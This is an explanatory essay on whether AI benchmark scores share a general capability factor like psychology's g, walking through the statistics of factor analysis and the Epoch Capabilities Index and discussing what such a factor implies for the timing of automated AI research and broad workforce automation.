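# Is There a General Capability Factor Across AI Systems, and What Does It Imply for Automating Research?

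## What a general factor is and what it would mean for AI

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of what scores on many different tests have in common. The idea dates from 1904 in psychology and rests on the observation that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) draw this parallel explicitly in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand school mathematics problems scored by the percentage of right answers.

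Even if one number predicted how a model does on most benchmarks, progress on that number would not necessarily bring an automated AI researcher and an automated accountant at about the same time. Skills can improve together but reach the level needed for automation at different times. A small table of invented scores illustrates this.

### Models, tests and correlations

| | Mathematics | Programming | Bookkeeping |
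|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 15 |
| Model C | 65 | 50 | 25 |
| Model D | 75 | 70 | 20 |
| Model E | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| *A person who does this work for a living* | *70* | *75* | *95* |

Leave the last row aside for a moment. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. To get it for mathematics and programming, take each model's distance from the average on both tests, multiply the two distances, and add up the products over all five models. Then divide by a term that keeps the answer between −1 and +1:

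r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here the products add up to 1,290 and the divisor is about 1,390, so r is 0.93. Mathematics and bookkeeping correlate at 0.92, and programming and bookkeeping at 0.80. All three values are positive, so the tests form a "positive manifold", which means that scores on every pair of tests correlate positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds the practical condition that each correlation must be based on at least five models with scores on both tests. A positive manifold still allows exceptions, such as Model B, which is worse than Model C at mathematics but better at programming.

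The last row shows the person's scores, which played no part in these calculations. Model E beats the person at mathematics and programming but earns less than half the person's score at bookkeeping. Halving every model's bookkeeping score would not change the correlations, because a correlation ignores how high or low the scores on a test are overall. Statisticians extract a general factor from correlations like these, so it describes how models differ from one another and does not show how any of them compares with an accountant.

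### The pattern in people

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman found the pattern in schoolchildren. He collected preparatory-school boys' examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, tested how well they could distinguish pitches, and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. Every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between musical talent and distinguishing pitches. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with distinguishing pitches.

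He explained this by proposing that different branches of intellectual activity are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", meaning that some draw on it more than others. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that the common function had a correlation of 0.99 with classics and 0.70 with music. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the common function accounts for, which is about half for music.

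The evidence was thin by later standards. The pitch results are based on the 22 boys who took music lessons, and two of the corrected correlations elsewhere in the paper were 1.01 and 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

In 1904 the name for the common function was "General Intelligence". By the time of *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman was writing of a "general factor" and using the letter g. He split each person's score on each test into two parts:

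score = (weight of g in the test × the person's g) + (weight of s in the test × the person's s for that test)

A person's g is the same on every test, while s, the specific factor, changes from one test to the next. Spearman described g as "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and psychologists still disagree about what produces it.

He had also found an exception as early as 1904. Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated more closely than one common function could explain, and so did French prose and French dictation. He calculated that what the two Latin papers shared overlapped by 74% with what the two French papers shared, and that the other 26% was specific to each language. Psychologists came to call these language-specific factors group factors, meaning factors shared by several but not all of the tests in a set.

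The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) scheme, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, treats group factors as a permanent part of the structure of abilities, which it arranges in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities such as induction or reading comprehension. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly with one another make up the broad abilities of the middle layer. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) counts seventeen broad abilities, including working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top layer is g. Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised intelligence, come up often in arguments about AI. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and practised skills.

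*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) recounts how Richard Woodcock, an author of intelligence tests, agreed on the label "Cattell-Horn-Carroll" with Horn and Carroll in 1999 as a convenient umbrella for two similar theories. Horn and Carroll never agreed about the top layer, g. Carroll thought g might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, though he conceded in print that it might turn out to be a "mathematical artifact". Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. A person can therefore accept the broad abilities and reject g as a real thing, and anyone who looks at AI benchmarks can do the same.

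### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the confusion about general ability in AI comes from the word "general". In discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), it can mean that scores on different tests correlate, that a system can do many things, or that it can do them as well as people can.

Gignac and Szodorai define AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across a diverse range of tasks, which is how psychology defines general intelligence. They argue that g appears among people at every level of ability, so generality cannot itself be a level of ability. Most people who use the term AGI would find it strange that, under this definition, a population of weak models could show a strong general factor, while a single model could not show one however capable it was, because there would be no other models to compare it with.

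Breadth, by contrast, is a property of a single model. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected score over a range of tasks, given how likely each task is to come up. If the three tests in the table are equally likely, Model E scores 70 and Model D scores 55. This definition doesn't require an underlying "intelligence" that produces the scores. A model might be broad because of one powerful faculty, or because its developers trained it on many separate skills.

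To measure breadth, someone has to choose the tasks and how much each one counts. If bookkeeping gets eight tenths of the weight, Model E's score drops from 70 to 49, even though the model is the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that when a party claims to have reached AGI, performance is "only as general as the task set", and that party picks the set. Someone also has to decide how much breadth is enough. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI scheme rated performance in steps but had only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a later proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for five degrees, in which a level-four system can work across most domains of human thought and a level-five system across all of them.

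The term "AGI" has also implied parity with people from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. For the comparison with people, the 2026 paper proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and would record what percentage of them a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". A system could meet both standards and still be worse than a practising accountant or research engineer at their job, because neither standard is based on people in those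 professions.

Hendrycks and colleagues built their test as a checklist of abilities from the CHC scheme, not as a search for g. The scheme's broad abilities come from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. The test gives ten of these abilities equal weight and compares an AI system with a person on each. It does not examine whether AI models' own scores correlate in the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that their score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

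### Two kinds of automation

AI research, also called AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes designing models, preparing training data, writing and debugging code, running experiments and deciding which experiment to run next. Full automation of AI research means that AI does every task in this work at least as well as the people it replaces, with no human needed. A laboratory where AI handles nineteen of twenty tasks may work much faster than before, but it has not fully automated its research.

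Broad workforce automation means that AI does a large share of the paid work across many occupations. The term has no natural threshold. It could mean half of all the work people do at a computer, or nine tenths of all paid work, including nursing and plumbing, which is a far bolder claim. A forecast of broad automation means little unless the forecaster specifies which share and which work. Otherwise, two forecasters can appear to disagree when they are predicting different events.

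The order in which AI research and other work are automated matters because an automated AI researcher produces better AI, which may then be better at both other work and AI research. If broad automation comes first, voters, employers and governments see machines take over ordinary work while AI still improves at a pace set by human researchers, so they have some time to argue about wages, taxes and regulation. If AI research is automated first, progress could speed up inside a handful of companies while most offices look much as they did the year before, and employment statistics would give little warning. Both the likelier order and the size of the speed-up are disputed.

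Even a perfect general factor would not by itself determine the order in which AI matches people in different jobs. The order also depends on how high a model must score on the common scale to match the people in each job, and on whether the benchmarks behind the scale cover what the job demands. For example, skill at AI research and skill at accounting might both rise in exact step with one capability score, with AI matching researchers at 100 and accountants at 140. If the score rises by 20 points a year, AI matches accountants two years after it matches researchers. If automated research raises the pace to 80 points a year, the gap shrinks to six months. If the two thresholds were swapped and the score rose by 20 points a year, AI would match accountants two years before it could automate AI research.

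## How a factor is extracted from a table of scores

### From scores to a first component

The invented table of five models and three tests is enough to show the whole procedure, which starts with standardising the scores. This means subtracting the test's average from each score, then dividing by the test's standard deviation, which measures how widely the models spread around the average. Model E's 40 in bookkeeping is 18 points above the average of 22, and the standard deviation is 11.5, so the standardised score is 1.56. Its 90 in mathematics becomes 1.31. Relative to the other models, then, Model E does best in bookkeeping, although that is the only test on which the person beat it.

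Next, we arrange the three correlations between the tests in a square table, the correlation matrix. This matrix is R = ZᵀZ/(n − 1), where Z is the table of standardised scores and n is the number of models.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Programming | 0.93 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Bookkeeping | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1 |

A principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The first component has the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the spread just by choosing bigger weights. The weights v solve the equation

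Rv = λv

where λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum (the square of its standard deviation). For the invented table, the weights are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, and the eigenvalue is 2.76. Every standardised test has a variance of 1, so three tests have a total variance of 3, and the first component accounts for 2.76/3, or 92%. Two more components, uncorrelated with the first and with each other, have eigenvalues of 0.20 and 0.04. On the first component Model E scores 2.38, Model D 0.62 and Model A −2.06.

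A test's loading measures how strongly the test reflects a factor. It is usually the correlation between the test and the component, which equals the test's weight times √λ. Here the loadings are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.94. Some papers call the weights loadings, which can mislead. Krakauer, for example, gives values of 0.44 to 0.46 for five AI benchmarks, which look weak beside the 0.70 that Spearman estimated for music. Multiplying them by the square root of Krakauer's first eigenvalue, 4.50, gives loadings of 0.93 to 0.98.

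### Why the number of tests matters

Studies often report the first component's share of the variance as a measure of how strong the general factor is. That share depends on how many tests there are. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r. Every row of the correlation matrix then adds up to 1 + (k − 1)r, which is the first eigenvalue, and all the other eigenvalues are 1 − r. The first component's share is

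(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

| Number of tests | Correlation between each pair | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.73 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 54% |
| 12 | 0 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 62.5% |

The first component's share of the variance depends partly on the number of tests, so shares from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. Even if twelve tests have nothing in common, the first component accounts for 8% of the variance, because it always accounts for at least one test's worth. Four tests that all correlate at 0.50 give a larger share than twelve that do. For a fairer comparison, we can convert each share back into a correlation with r = (k × share − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of tests. This gives 0.50 for both sets in the second example.

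The correction shrinks as correlations rise. If the first component accounts for 90% of the variance on five tests, the implied correlation is 0.875, which would still give 88.5% on twelve tests. In real data the correlations differ from pair to pair, so putting their average into the formula gives the lowest share the first component could have.

### Components and factors

Principal components account for all the variance in the scores, including variance that belongs to one test alone, such as the quirks of its questions. Factor analysis tries to account only for the variance that tests share. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, a 2025 paper that treats benchmarks as test questions and models as the people answering them, uses factor analysis for this reason. The simplest version, the single-factor equation, is a shorter form of Spearman's:

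score on test j = aⱼ × g + eⱼ

Here aⱼ is the test's loading on g, and eⱼ combines Spearman's specific factor with luck. Under this equation, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are 0.50, each loading is √0.50, or 0.71, and g accounts for half the variance of every test. g's share is the same with four tests as with twelve, so factor analysis avoids the problem in the table above. If the tests are uncorrelated, g's share is zero.

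Factor analysis can give impossible results when there are few models. The three-test table has only five, which is too few to estimate the loading of mathematics. The equation gives a squared loading of 0.93 × 0.92/0.80, or 1.07, so the loading would be 1.03, above the maximum of 1.

Both principal component analysis and the usual form of factor analysis are exploratory, meaning that any test may load on any factor and the researcher names the factors afterwards. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes rotation, a common extra step that redistributes the loadings so that each test loads heavily on few factors. Rotation makes the factors easier to name but does not improve their fit to the correlations. It can also split up a general factor that was visible in the unrotated results.

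In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first decides which tests may load on which factors, then checks how closely the resulting equations reproduce the observed correlations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six such structures on the answers that more than 4,000 language models gave to questions from six benchmarks. One was the single-factor equation. Another was hierarchical, like the layers of the CHC scheme:

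score on test j in group k = aⱼ × fₖ + eⱼ

fₖ = cₖ × g + dₖ

The general factor g contributes to a group factor fₖ, such as mathematical ability, and the group factor contributes to the score. The term dₖ is the part of mathematical ability that g doesn't account for. In a bifactor model, each test instead reflects g directly, along with a separate factor for its group:

score on test j in group k = aⱼ × g + bⱼ × sₖ + eⱼ

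The group factors sₖ are uncorrelated with g and with one another. If two mathematics tests each load 0.8 on g and 0.4 on the mathematics factor, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.80. Each correlates at only 0.64 with a programming test that also loads 0.8 on g. The extra 0.16 comes from the mathematics factor and is like the overlap Spearman found between his two Latin papers.

The bifactor model is more flexible than the hierarchical one because it lets the relative contributions of g and the rest of mathematical ability vary between mathematics tests, while the hierarchical model keeps them in the same proportion. Flexible models tend to fit better whether or not they are true. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, the flexible structures still fitted well. The most flexible of the six, a bifactor model with correlated group factors,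 reproduced the correlations best but predicted answers held back from the analysis poorly, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary bifactor model scored 0.95. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence for a bifactor structure.

### How many factors to keep

A table of twelve tests always yields twelve components, most of them noise. The oldest shortcut for choosing which to keep is the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test does.

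Chance alone produces eigenvalues above 1. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) gives the approximate range of eigenvalues for k unrelated tests and n models as (1 − √(k/n))² to (1 + √(k/n))². With twelve tests and 48 models, that is 0.25 to 2.25. With 1,200 models it narrows to 0.81 to 1.21. The Kaiser rule ignores this, so it regularly keeps too many factors, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for four recent models on four benchmarks, and warns that four models cannot confirm a second factor. Four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, and with random scores the second would often exceed 1.

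Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed line with one that depends on the size of the table:

1. Generate many random tables with the same numbers of models and tests. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a version that shuffles each column of the real table separately, which keeps every test's scores but destroys the correlations.
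2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random table.
3. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the average first eigenvalue in the random tables, or, on a stricter version, the 95th percentile.
4. Compare the second with the random second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) recounts a 1986 comparison of five rules in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate, and about 65% of its errors were to keep too many factors. With AI benchmarks it may keep too few, because their first factor is so large. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this problem "shadowing". If the first of twelve eigenvalues is 9, the other eleven add up to 3 and average 0.27. A second factor might be four times that average and still be smaller than the second eigenvalue of a random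 table, where no large factor has used up the variance. One remedy is to remove the first factor before testing for a second.

The participation ratio is a different kind of count. It squares the sum of the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares:

(Σλ)²/Σλ²

The result runs from 1, when one component has all the variance, to k, when the components are all equal. It can be a fraction, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of counting the components that aren't zero. Two made-up sets of twelve tests show how far the three methods can differ:

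| | All pairs correlate at 0.50 | Two groups of six: 0.80 within a group, 0.60 between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 6.5, then eleven of 0.5 | 8.6, 1.4, then ten of 0.2 |
| Kaiser rule | 1 factor | 2 factors |
| Parallel analysis, 48 models | 1 factor | 1 factor |
| Parallel analysis, 1,200 models | 1 factor | 2 factors |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 1.9 |

One factor explains all the correlations in the left-hand column, yet the participation ratio is higher there than in the right-hand column because it counts variance specific to single tests as well as shared variance. The tests in the right-hand column form two groups, but parallel analysis misses the second factor with 48 models because the second eigenvalue in a random table of that size is usually above 1.5. The "number of dimensions" reported in a paper therefore depends on the method, and readers need to know which one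 was used.

Similar disagreements appear in real AI data. Parallel analysis kept one factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), though each paper used its own models and tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied two versions of parallel analysis to the same eight measures, and one gave three factors while the other gave two.

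### What the choice of models does to the result

Correlations also depend on which models are in the table. Suppose twelve tests correlate at 0.73 because of a single general factor, and the models' general ability follows a bell curve. Leaving out the weaker half of the models cuts the variance in general ability to about 36% of its original value, while the variance peculiar to each test stays the same. The correlation then falls to about 0.50, the first component's share of the variance falls from 75% to 54%, and the participation ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.2.

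Wang found a participation ratio of 2.11 for twelve benchmarks across 295 models, and 4.80 for the same benchmarks across the better-scoring half. The bell-curve calculation predicts a rise from 2.11 to about 4.3 with only one general factor throughout, so most of the increase can be explained without the further dimensions that Wang believes become visible among strong models. *BenchScope* (2026) accordingly treats the participation ratio as a property of a benchmark and a set of models together, which researchers should recalculate as new models appear.

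Including models from many years has the opposite effect. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which inflates the correlations. For example, if two skills are unrelated among models of the same year, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and both improve by 20 points a year, they will correlate at 0.89 across models spread evenly over five successive years. Date adjustment, which removes the part of each score predicted by the model's release date, would reduce this correlation to zero.

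Near-duplicate models make the results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on public leaderboards are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If 1,200 entries come from 48 base models, parallel analysis still compares them with random tables of 1,200 independent models, where the eigenvalues rarely exceed 1.21. With 48 independent models, that threshold would be much higher. Chance patterns among the base models can therefore be mistaken for additional factors, and the quirks of whichever company's models have the most copies can look like a distinct ability. The effect on the first factor is harder to predict, because a family that ranges from very small to very large models strengthens it, while many copies of similar size may weaken it.

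Saturated tests, on which most models score close to the maximum, usually make the general factor look weaker. If ten models score between 97% and 99%, the differences among them come mostly from luck and faulty questions, so they correlate only weakly with differences on other tests. Tests too hard for nearly every model have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. When a table mixes both kinds, the easy tests separate only the weak models and the hard tests only the strong ones, so a second factor may appear that reflects difficulty rather than a separate skill.

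### Linking benchmarks that different models took

A principal-component analysis needs a score in every cell, but tables of AI results have many gaps. Few people run a 2020 model on a new benchmark, and developers stop reporting tests that have become too easy. Krakauer's table contains 42% of the possible scores, and only 19 of the 39 models have results on all five of his main benchmarks. Dropping the incomplete models tends to narrow the range of ability and therefore understate the general factor. Researchers can instead calculate each correlation from the models with scores on both tests, but the correlations may then be inconsistent with one another. For example, no single set of models could produce correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 among three tests. A matrix of such correlations has a negative eigenvalue, so the positive ones add up to more than the total variance, and the first component's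 share can come out too high.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid the correlation matrix altogether. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

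score(m, b) = σ(αb(Cm − Db))

Cm is the model's capability, Db is the benchmark's difficulty, and αb is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models that took more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both and scored 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, a score of 73% puts the third model one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and 12% puts it two units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore three units harder, and the new model is three units more capable than the old one. Ho and colleagues estimated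 all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from 1,324 scores across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table.

The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty level. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark sensitive over a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range with less precision. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which tests machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35.

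The equation does not fix the zero point or the size of the unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has also replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

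The method assumes that capability has one dimension. The equation gives each model a single number, Cm, and would do so even if the benchmarks measured four unrelated skills, so the existence of the ECI is not evidence for a general factor. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The relevant evidence is how well the single number predicts the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variance on average, though it would account for some of the variance even if skills were separate, as long as all of them improved over time. Some prediction errors were also consistent, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved locating photographs.

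Adding dimensions to the scale requires more data than anyone has. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, used a larger table with only 6% of the cells filled. Repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family usually improves on the last. When data are this sparse, a one-dimensional scale may be the only one that produces stable results, whatever the true number of abilities.

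Gaps and uninformative scores bias the ECI in other ways too. Developers may publish only their better results, which raises their models' estimated capability and hides their weaknesses. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself to limit this. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models had scored well on them yet. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the index, so a subject with many benchmarks counts for more than one with few.

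### A scale without a natural unit

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that ECI points are not like degrees on a thermometer. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but the size of an ECI point comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose.

Under the S-curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit of capability, as does a rise from 88% to 95%. Under a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the first gain would be about three times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues found that the straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variance in scores and the S-curve for 86.4%, a difference too small to choose between them. Lewis adds that if each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models, because any stretching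 of the scale that kept the order would fit equally well.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis replies that the first claim is true only because Epoch stipulates it. He compares it to asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same amount of "smarter" as the one from 130 to 145.

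Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. He is more worried that the set of benchmarks keeps changing. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Lewis observes that many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time companies released models trained for such tasks, and that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The index may therefore have come to favour what the new models did best. He says this is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern. The test for acceleration is also weak, with a false positive rate averaging 38% in simulated data that had no acceleration.

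Giving every benchmark the same slope would not solve the problem. The units would then have a clear meaning in terms of the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but doubling those odds in mathematics is not the same as being twice as good at mathematics.

Lewis's objection mostly preserves the order of models on the scale, but it weakens claims about how far apart they are and how fast AI is improving. In the earlier example, AI matched researchers at a score of 100 and accountants at 140. Stretching the scale could move 140 to 200, but AI would still match researchers first. The forecast of a two-year gap is less secure, because it assumes that scores keep rising by 20 points a year. Progress that is steady on one scale speeds up or slows down on another, so extending a straight line on each would give different dates.

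## What factor analyses of AI benchmark scores have found

Benchmark scores nearly always correlate positively across AI models, and the largest shared factor typically accounts for between half and three quarters of the variance. Researchers agree much less about what other factors there are. Some keep only one factor and others as many as eight, mostly because they analysed different models and tests and used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

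### From three abilities to a general factor

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published what they believed was the first such analysis. They took their scores from HELM, a public set of results on language tasks, and kept 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The 27 tasks ranged from summarising news stories to solving school mathematics problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, although a few were close to zero or slightly negative.

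The Hull method, which stops adding factors once the improvement in fit no longer justifies the extra complexity, selected three factors. Together they accounted for about four fifths of the variance. Comprehension was the largest, at 33%. The other two were reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of a text.

Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models have more than one underlying ability. They found three factors, which were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but these overlapped. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation across the 27 tasks was 0.56, which means that the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variance. The same scores can therefore yield three factors or one large general component, depending on which analysis the researcher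 chooses.

The three factors also depend heavily on a handful of models. Two large InstructGPT models, which are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions, scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on reasoning. No other model scored above 1.04, and those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On language modelling, one small InstructGPT model scored 4 standard deviations below average and accounts for more than half the variance.

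Eight of the 29 models had received extra training called instruction tuning. This training correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modelling factor, which makes sense because it teaches a model to answer people instead of continuing a text. The split between the two factors could therefore mostly reflect one training method.

The three factors reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.61 on the Tucker-Lewis index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from such a small sample, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with few models. It sorted the tasks into nearly the same three groups. However, it used the same 29 models, so it did not test whether the groups would remain without the InstructGPT models.

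Ilić and Gignac had far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded benchmark scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates, mostly by filtering out models with similar names, which left 591. Their findings barely changed when they removed fewer models and kept 2,415.

They built 12 tests from four public benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two words fits a blank. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exams. They assigned three tests to each of four abilities from the CHC scheme: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and subject knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

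The hierarchical structure that Ilić and Gignac had planned to confirm did not work, because the fitted model gave two of the four abilities negative residual variance. Residual variance is the part of an ability's variance that the general factor does not account for, so a negative value would mean that the general factor accounted for more than all of that ability's variance.

Ilić and Gignac then explored the data without specifying a structure in advance. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model scored only 0.81 on the Tucker-Lewis index of model fit. A two-factor model scored 0.87, but its factors correlated at 0.78, and HellaSwag had an impossible-looking loading of 1.07 on the first. They finally chose a bifactor model with a single group factor, shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They also added direct links between three pairs of very similar tests,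 such as the European and US history exams, which correlated at 0.97. This model scored 0.98 on the index.

In the bifactor model, the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. The tests' loadings on it range from 0.64 to 0.96, and the test with the highest loading mixes algebra, statistics and econometrics questions. The group factor is weaker, with an average loading of 0.50.

Ilić and Gignac adjusted this structure to fit the same 591 models, so the good fit is weak evidence that its details are right. The evidence for a large general dimension is much stronger, because an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests means the first component explains at least 75% of the variance under any structure. The lack of a separate fluid-reasoning factor doesn't mean much, because two of the three fluid-reasoning tests consisted of mathematics problems, and Ilić and Gignac rated their measures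 of fluid reasoning as acceptable at best.

### Whether the factor is larger than the human one

The corresponding figures for people are lower. Ilić and Gignac cite average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests, and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac think part of the difference comes from reliability, the share of the variance in a test's scores that is not measurement error. The AI tests had a median reliability of 0.97. For the Wechsler scales, a standard intelligence test for adults, the manual gives an average of 0.88, but Ilić and Gignac suspect 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. A model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, and long tests are more reliable than short ones. Among the six shortest AI tests, with roughly 50 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

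The AI tests also covered a narrower range of abilities, with none measuring spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Tests of similar abilities tend to correlate more strongly. For example, the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, which is closer to the AI figure.

Neither explanation fully explains the gap alone, but the two together might. For two equally reliable tests, dividing their correlation by their reliability removes the effect of measurement error. The corrected correlation is about 0.75 for the AI tests. For the human verbal tests, it is 0.69 to 0.80 if their reliability is between 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap disappears. If their reliability is 0.88, as the manual reports, the corrected correlation is only 0.63 to 0.68 and some of the gap remains. It is therefore unclear whether the general factor is really stronger in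 AI models than in people who take comparable tests.

The mix of models probably also raises the correlations. Scores on the two history exams had standard deviations of about 30 percentage points, and their distribution suggests two clusters, one near the 25% expected from guessing and the other far above it. When some models can handle the exams and others can only guess, the same models score high or low on every exam, which makes the correlations very high. This may explain much of the 0.98 to 0.99 correlations among the three subject-knowledge tests.

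### One factor or eight

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks, close to the 0.73 found in the 2024 study, which used older models and easier tests.

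| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.93 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.92 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.88 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a computer's command line | 0.83 |
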